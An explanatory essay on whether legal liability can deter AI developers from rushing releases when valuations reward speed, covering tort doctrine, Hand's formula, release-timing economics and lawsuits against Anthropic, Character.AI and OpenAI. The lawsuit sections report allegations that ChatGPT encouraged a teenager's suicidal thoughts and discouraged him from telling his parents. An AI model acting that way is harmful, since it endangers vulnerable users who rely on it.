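# Can legal liability deter risky AI deployment when company valuations reward speed?

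## How is legal liability supposed to make a company careful?

Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm one causes others. It compensates victims and gives anyone who runs a risky business a reason to prevent harm. But an AI developer that deploys a system before its rivals do may gain billions in market value, while any payment for damage may come years later. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), liability is the default way the United States governs frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

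### Torts, damages and settlements

The relevant body of law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Daniel Filan, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives car accidents, punches in the face and medical malpractice as examples. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Because this duty does not come from a contract, the company owes it to strangers as well as to customers.

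Negligence, the failure to take that care, is the usual ground for a claim. The victim has to prove the failure, and courts look for evidence in expert opinion, industry custom and any safety statute the company broke. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. But he argues that a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent would have no negligence claim against the developer, because the duty of care covers purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

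Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that the economist Steven Shavell criticised in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Frontier AI development might qualify, since few firms do it and the harm could be very large, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are slow to extend strict liability to new activities.

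Product liability, which covers injuries from defective goods, is less strict than its reputation suggests. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it is truly strict only for manufacturing defects. A victim who blames the design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and one who blames the warnings has to show that they were inadequate, which comes close to proving negligence. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a car with a badly fitted brake, whereas a model's bad behaviour normally affects every copy. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that victims of a malfunctioning model could use the strict part of the doctrine. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, and a developer that deploys a model only internally has not sold it to anyone.

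A victim who wins receives compensatory damages, which should leave her as well off as if the injury had never happened. Sometimes a jury can add punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. Weil told Filan that American courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to the compensatory damages.

Few claims reach a verdict, mainly because trials are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive. Suppose a claim has an even chance of winning $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. On average, the victim would gain $400,000 from a trial and the company would lose $600,000, so both would do better to settle for any amount in between. Settlement amounts still depend on the verdict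 that the parties expect, so a rule that makes negligence easier to prove also raises what companies pay to settle.

### How damages change the company's sums

When a developer sells access to a model, the price reflects the developer's costs and the customer's benefit, but not the risk to people outside the sale. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and say that a company internalises the cost when it has to bear it.

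Shavell sets out the standard argument. A company spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that never pays for accidents minimises x alone, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, so it also minimises x + p(x)h and chooses the level of care that is best for society.

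Negligence leads to the same level of care in a different way. The court sets a standard, ideally the x that minimises the total, and a company that meets it owes nothing. Spending more than the standard requires would be wasteful, while falling short would expose the company to the whole of the expected harm, which is more than it would save. The drawback is that the court must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took, as well as measuring the harm, which is all that strict liability requires.

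The best-known test of whether someone took enough care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker, was punctured by its propeller, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if the burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury (B < PL). Hand did not assign numbers to these three factors. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the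 owner had to bear a share of the loss.

For an AI developer, B (the burden of taking a precaution) might be the cost of another round of testing. P (the probability of harm) is much harder to settle, at least for the worst outcomes. Weil acknowledges that people who work on AI safety disagree deeply about those.

### Care, quantity and the date of release

A company decides both how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules affect the second decision differently. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, and may go out on a whim even though every mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Strict liability makes him consider that risk too. A strictly liable taxi firm raises its fares to cover the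 cost of accidents that happen despite careful driving, so people take fewer rides.

Customers, unlike pedestrians, can put pressure on a business to be careful. Diners who know how likely a restaurant is to poison them will pay less to eat there or go elsewhere, so a dirty restaurant loses business. Users of an AI system may exert some pressure of this kind if they understand the risk, but bystanders cannot.

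Ramakrishnan disputes that strict liability is simply the better rule for AI, because foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI systems run, also benefit many people who never pay for them. A developer that paid for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit might release too little. Much of the dispute between the two rules therefore depends on whether the benefits developers don't collect are large compared with the harms they don't compensate, and nobody has measured either with much confidence.

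Choosing a release date involves both of Shavell's decisions, how much care to take and how much of the activity to do. Launching before the tests are finished is a failure of care, and plaintiffs already make this argument. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its model GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

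A developer may have run every existing test and still be unsure whether its system is safe. The remaining precaution is to wait for better tests, and Weil wants liability to influence that decision too. He told Filan that a developer which sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait six months, until researchers have better tools for examining how models work. A negligence claim would be hard to win here, because the court would have to find that releasing a thoroughly tested system in March instead of September was itself unreasonable. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide that. If a March release is more likely to cause harm, and the company expects to pay for that harm, it has a financial reason to wait.

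In Hand's terms, the burden B is now what the company loses by waiting. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat this as a timing problem in cybersecurity, where a lab can give defenders a new model before attackers get it. The best head start for the lab to give defenders balances the extra protection against the opportunity cost of delay. A company will tend to put that cost higher than society would, because some of the business it loses by waiting goes to a rival, which is little loss to the public.

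Rivalry also affects which losses can slow a company down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The model assumes that the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize and that a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Each suffers the catastrophe whichever of them causes it, so the loss cancels out when a competitor compares deploying with waiting, and a bigger catastrophe delays neither of them. Damages that fall only on the competitor responsible do not cancel out. Tan finds that they stop the two from deploying at an expected loss once they reach twice the harm that either would suffer, which in a two-player model is the whole harm to society. If coming second is still worth a reasonable amount, companies have more reason to wait even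 without liability.

### Expected liability and the multiplier

A company's expected liability for a given harm is p × q × H, where p is the chance of the harm, q is the chance that the company has to pay for it, and H is the size of the harm. In his basic argument, Shavell assumes that q is 1. In practice, some injurers escape liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

Suppose a $10 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $30 million to $10 million, which saves society twice what the precaution costs, so a company that refused to take it would fail Hand's test. But if the company pays in only 40% of the cases in which it does the harm, its expected liability falls from $12 million to $4 million. That $8 million saving is less than the precaution costs, so a company that considers only its own finances will skip it.

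| What the company pays | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Worth $10 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, every time | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| $1 billion, in 40% of cases | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million | No |
| $2.5 billion, in 40% of cases | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

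The last row shows the remedy that Polinsky and Shavell (1998) proposed in *Punitive Damages*. If the injurer pays with probability q, the court should multiply the damages by 1/q. Here the multiplier is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the firm would owe $1 billion in compensation and $1.5 billion in punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In Shavell's example, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay them, but a firm that causes harm in plain view should not, because they would lead it to take excessive precautions or give up a worthwhile business.

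American courts look for malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, so a developer that was merely careless would normally pay only compensation, even if it was hard to catch. A court willing to raise damages to account for how often companies escape liability would have trouble estimating that rate, because most cases in which a company escaped never reached court.

The example also assumes that q stays at 40% whether or not the company takes the precaution, which suits strict liability better than negligence. Under an error-free negligence rule, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would save the full $12 million and find the precaution worth buying without a multiplier. This is an advantage of negligence, but it depends on the court being able to see which precautions the company skipped.

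The size of the award matters, but victims must also be willing to sue. Shavell imagines a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. A lawsuit would cost the victim 200. The victim won't spend 200 to recover 100, so the injurer doesn't take care, and society loses 100 each time. If victims could commit to suing, the injurer would take care, and the average cost, including lawsuits, would be 4. Victims who sue must also prove who caused their loss, which may be impossible for some AI harms, and the defendant must have enough money to pay.

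Finally, the people who choose the release date have to care about damages the company may not have to pay until long afterwards. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, several years and sometimes decades pass between filing a claim and final judgment. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats $1 billion due in ten years as about $386 million today, and a manager who expects to have left by then may give it even less weight. Bad publicity can come sooner. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies in which the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. However, he also expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

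## What does an AI company gain by releasing sooner?

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profit, so its price depends on how much profit investors expect and when they expect it. They discount later profit, just as a company discounts damages it may owe in ten years' time. The value of the company is the sum of every year's expected profit, discounted in this way:

V = π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + π₃/(1 + r)³ + …

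Here π₁ is next year's profit, π₂ is profit the year after, and r is the discount rate. If profit grows forever at a steady rate g, the sum is π₁/(r − g), which is very sensitive to g. At a discount rate of 10%, a company with $10 billion of profit next year is worth $250 billion if investors expect 6% growth and $333 billion if they expect 7%. A product that leads investors to raise their growth forecast can therefore add far more to the company's value than it earns in sales.

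The valuation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, depends heavily on such forecasts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is about $1.8 billion of operating profit for the quarter, or $7.4 billion a year. In mid-2026 investors had valued the company at about $965 billion, roughly 130 times that annual profit.

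### Valuations and the cost of waiting

These valuations rose quickly. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, when its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was a little over $5 billion. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with a run rate of $14 billion. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion that October and $852 billion in March 2026, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month.

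The gain from speed, G, is only the part of a company's value that it would lose by releasing later. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have gained much of their value even if every model had come out two months later.

Suppose a six-week delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profit back by six weeks and changes nothing else. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company loses 1.1% of its value, or about $11 billion on a valuation of $965 billion. The loss would be smaller if later models kept to their original schedule, and larger if investors used a higher discount rate. If the delay also let a rival permanently take 2% of Anthropic's future profit, Anthropic would lose another $19 billion. Nobody has measured how much profit a company loses to rivals when it delays a release, so G could be well above or below these figures.

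### Which gains depend on being first?

A better model brings in revenue whenever it comes out, but being first matters most when customers would otherwise have chosen a rival and stayed there. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writes that switching is hard because past conversations don't transfer easily, and because a business may have built one developer's coding agent into its software or tuned its prompts to one model.

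In 2025, customers seemed attached to closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching between models is unusually easy, closed models handled about 80% of traffic between May and September of that year. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), against $0.23 for open models. But by July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had only 23% of the traffic. The two shares aren't directly comparable, and those developers' traffic had grown nearly fortyfold in eighteen months. Still, customers do switch when the saving is large enough. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

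A lead may also be too short to use. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the model was nearly as capable as the best American ones. Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, and Anthropic soon overtook it with Claude Opus 5.

Developers also learn from users' conversations and corrections, which rivals cannot buy. An earlier release gives a developer this data sooner, but a later release would provide it too. Taboga considers it an open question how long the advantage lasts, because competitors can train their models on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

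A high valuation makes capital cheaper. A company that raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion gives up 5% of itself, whereas at $500 billion it gives up 10%. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the terms of its fundraising matter a great deal. Job candidates also value an offer of shares more if they expect the price to rise. But caution can attract them too. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for.

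Finally, a developer can use a new model to build the next one. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop" by having AI systems develop their own successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, a six-week delay now could later put the company more than six weeks behind. But this gain comes from using the model inside the company, so postponing only the public release would preserve much of it.

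### Evidence from share prices

An event study compares how a company's share price moves around an event with how it would be expected to move given market conditions. Measuring G this way requires a frontier developer with listed shares and a release date that changed unexpectedly. Anthropic had no listed shares before November 2026, so studies of earlier releases had to use other companies.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It ranks listed companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the top and bottom fifths around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over five days, shares in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference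 to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The difference was smaller around 36 releases by other developers.

Some of the movement came before the release date, so investors had partly anticipated the news. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, whose software helps app makers advertise. The study therefore measures how frontier releases affect the wider market, and a developer's own gain could be much larger or smaller.

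Investors can also be slow to recognise an important release. Terada (2025) found that ChatGPT's launch had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, although Microsoft was already a major investor in OpenAI. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%.

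Another approach is to look at what a release costs rivals. Taboga recorded price changes between July 15 and 17, 2026, around the release of Kimi K3:

| Company or index | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | −5.0% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | −1.8% |

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers that sold models similar to Moonshot's. The futures were bets on the two American companies' eventual share prices, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges where prices may be unreliable. Anthropic futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, so these figures don't suggest that Kimi K3 hurt Anthropic. Taboga did not adjust for the wider market, and company earnings reports, a fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran came on the same days. The pattern suggests that a new model mainly lowers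 the value of companies selling its closest substitutes, but we can't infer from it what Moonshot would have lost by releasing a month later.

One episode gives a rough idea of how much value a company loses by falling behind. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known, showing growth of 45% in three months, Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the company lost about 4% of its value, which would be $39 billion on a valuation of $965 billion. He considered the growth disappointing and linked it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. But he also mentioned a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about how one model retained their data, so the loss cannot be attributed entirely to a weaker position in the race.

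### Who gains and who bears the loss

Some of the benefit of a release goes to other companies' shareholders rather than the developer's. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% in value relative to others around the release of DeepSeek's model, which anyone could download and run. Those companies stood to save money by adopting it.

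Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can add $5 billion to its value by releasing a model early, with a 2% chance that the release causes $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. But the shareholders have a 98% chance of gaining $5 billion and a 2% chance of losing $50 billion, so their expected gain is $3.9 billion.

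Venture investors may want even more risk. A fund that puts $10 million into each of 20 companies can lose everything on 19 of them and still make two and a half times its money if the last one returns 50 times the investment. The fund therefore wants every company to aim for that return, and it loses only $10 million if a legal judgment bankrupts one. This describes a developer's early backers better than investors who buy in at a valuation near $1 trillion, where a fiftyfold return is hardly plausible. Some large investors also have less reason to care which developer wins because they have invested in more than one. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it loses less when one overtakes the other.

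Employees who own shares also gain when the price rises. After the company goes public, they can sell when the rules on employee sales allow it, perhaps years before a court awards damages. Until they sell, they may be more cautious than a venture fund, because their salary and much of their savings depend on the same company.

### What Anthropic told investors about delay

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. It said it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. EconoTimes reports no dollar estimate in the warning.

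Companies have a legal incentive to disclose anything that might go wrong, so such a warning doesn't show that management expects a large loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages on threats to the business in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. Most of what investors learn from such a filing concerns their own money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

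Anthropic's managers are freer than most to accept a lower share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, so outside investors cannot easily replace managers who choose to wait. Even so, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow the development of more capable models only if the whole industry did.

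### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, about a month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced its own delay. Amodei said the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

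Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, the degree to which it behaves as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. ABC News quoted him describing it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, so the decision took up staff as well as time.

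Neither ABC News nor Nolan reported that Amodei gave lawsuits or damages as a reason for the delay. This is only weak evidence that liability wasn't a motive, because a chief executive has little to gain from saying he fears being sued.

Other interruptions in 2026 also had causes other than liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

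Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45. They should have fallen if investors had thought mainly about lost time. For a company worth $965 billion, a 15.9% rise would be about $153 billion. The shares had first sold at $83 and opened at about $111 on their first day of trading, a gain of 34%. The November 30 rise recovered most of what they had lost since that opening.

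Investors may have decided that better security was worth a six-week delay, or that Amodei's call for new laws would slow rivals as well. They may equally have been reacting to something else, such as rumours over the preceding weekend, which Anthropic did not confirm, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The prospectus had also prepared investors for delays. If the delay reduced the company's value by about 1%, as in the simple calculation above, nobody could detect that loss in a one-day movement of 15.9%.

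## What have AI companies paid for harm, and what claims do they face?

The largest known payment by an AI developer for harm connected with its models is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers whose books it had copied from pirate websites. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) reports that the writers sued in August 2024, so the case took about a year to settle. Claims over deaths and injuries have moved more slowly, and the companies that settled some of them have not disclosed the amounts.

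### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The writers objected both to how Anthropic used their books and to how it got them. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not (see the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*).

Copyright law sets a range of statutory damages for each work, so an owner doesn't have to prove what the copying cost her. Even so, one author with a claim worth a few thousand dollars has little reason to sue a large company alone. On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class action, which allowed the owners of hundreds of thousands of books to sue together. The total at stake became the award per work multiplied by the number of works. The final list contained 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District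 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Basis for the award | Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent copying | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,000 | about $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful copying | $150,000 | $72 billion |

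Before the two sides agreed on a list of works, the possible damages looked even larger. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) put them at up to $1 trillion, which implies nearly 7 million works at the maximum rate. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* calculated $750 billion for 5 million books, but only $1.5 billion if two-fifths of them qualified and the jury awarded the minimum. It also noted that Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to exaggerate the stakes to the judge. In the end, a book counted only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time.

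A jury was unlikely to award anything near $72 billion, but even a 2% chance of that award has an expected cost of about $1.5 billion. Anthropic might also have had to pay before an appeals court could hear the case, because a losing defendant usually must post a bond to delay payment during an appeal. PPC Land's *Anthropic agrees to $1.5 billion settlement in largest copyright case* reports that the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, thought it "very unlikely" that Anthropic could get a bond for the full amount. With a trial set for December 1, Anthropic told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle.

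The $1.5 billion settlement was 0.8% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation that September. It was also more than a tenth of the $13 billion the company raised that month and nearly 30% of its annual revenue at the time. This was a serious expense for a company still spending investors' money, though Anthropic is paying it in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists the final instalment as $450 million in September 2027, which is under 0.05% of the company's mid-2026 valuation.

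The court gave final approval in July 2026. By then, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, a far higher share than in most class actions. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over past copying, so owners can still sue over what its models produce or anything it did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must destroy the pirated libraries but can keep selling Claude, because Alsup had found the training itself lawful. The payment therefore encourages developers to buy books rather than pirate them, but gives them very little reason to delay releasing a model.

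Other rights holders want payment too. In November 2026, Ontario's appeal court rejected OpenAI's argument that Canadian publishers should sue in the United States, The Canadian Press reported in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Developers have had some success in making such suits more expensive to bring. A federal judge ruled that one group of writers must sue Anthropic, Google, Apple and three other companies separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

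### Garcia v. Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a role-playing chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on AI and tort law, called the suit the most notable tort case against an AI developer at the time.

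Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and similar suits by families in other states, and did not disclose the terms. Character.AI had changed its product well before the settlement. It announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Regulators and senators were also pressing the company by that point, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

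### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died. They allege that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was available.

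OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards the same day and introduced parental controls the following month, but the lawsuit has moved slowly. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with about a dozen similar cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). That August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the new judge was still appointing the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

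The coordinated cases involve adults as well as children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four more private suits followed in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group behind them expects them to join the rest. Several states have also sued OpenAI. OpenAI has announced no settlement with the Raines.

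### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police.

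OpenAI faces 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Victims, relatives and the province accuse the company of negligence, and some also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the newer suits, saying it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

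The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the cases so that they could proceed in British Columbia, where it said the witnesses and records were (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A move could also greatly reduce what OpenAI would pay if it lost. In *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering, and the cap is still less than C$500,000 after adjustment for inflation. A California jury faces no such cap in a case like this.

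On December 7, OpenAI asked for dismissal on another ground, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

American law doesn't usually oblige anyone to protect strangers from another person's crimes. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, but OpenAI argues that it is not in a therapist's position. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder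 to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had found the shooter's chats worrying enough to ban her. But if a court based liability on this knowledge, a developer could face less liability by never looking at dangerous conversations.

Plaintiffs who rely on product liability have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Hyperdimensional describes a "liability wall" around software, which it attributes partly to the disclaimers users accept and partly to the difficulty of tying code to physical injury. Some software suits still proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In Garcia, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be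 hard to apply when the alleged defect is what the chatbot tends to say.

If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, a design defect will be easier to prove in California than in most states. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs there have been able to prove one by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without identifying a better design. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But ordinary consumers may not have settled expectations about how a chatbot should handle a suicidal teenager.

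Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the chatbot, and that the user's own decision does not break the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the act of the person who dies, though many make exceptions when the defendant could have foreseen it. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A murder adds a further step between the conversation and the victim. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg, when he refused to halt a suit over a murder-suicide, noted that the risks a developer knows about may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

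Developers can also argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech, or invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says Section 230 is unlikely to protect a chatbot, because the company's own system produces the words. Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could review the decision.

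Some claims have failed. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation.

Together, these hurdles reduce a plaintiff's chances much more than any one of them does alone. Suppose she must win on four independent points (duty, defect, causation and free speech) and has a 70% chance on each. Her chance of winning the case is 24%. The writers who sued Anthropic had a much simpler case, because a judge had already rejected the company's main defence by the time they settled.

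People who never used a chatbot may find it even harder to identify who owed them a duty of care. Even so, women who say that xAI's Grok made sexual deepfakes of them are suing in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A large class could help them as it helped the authors, but without a fixed sum per victim, they would have to prove much more.

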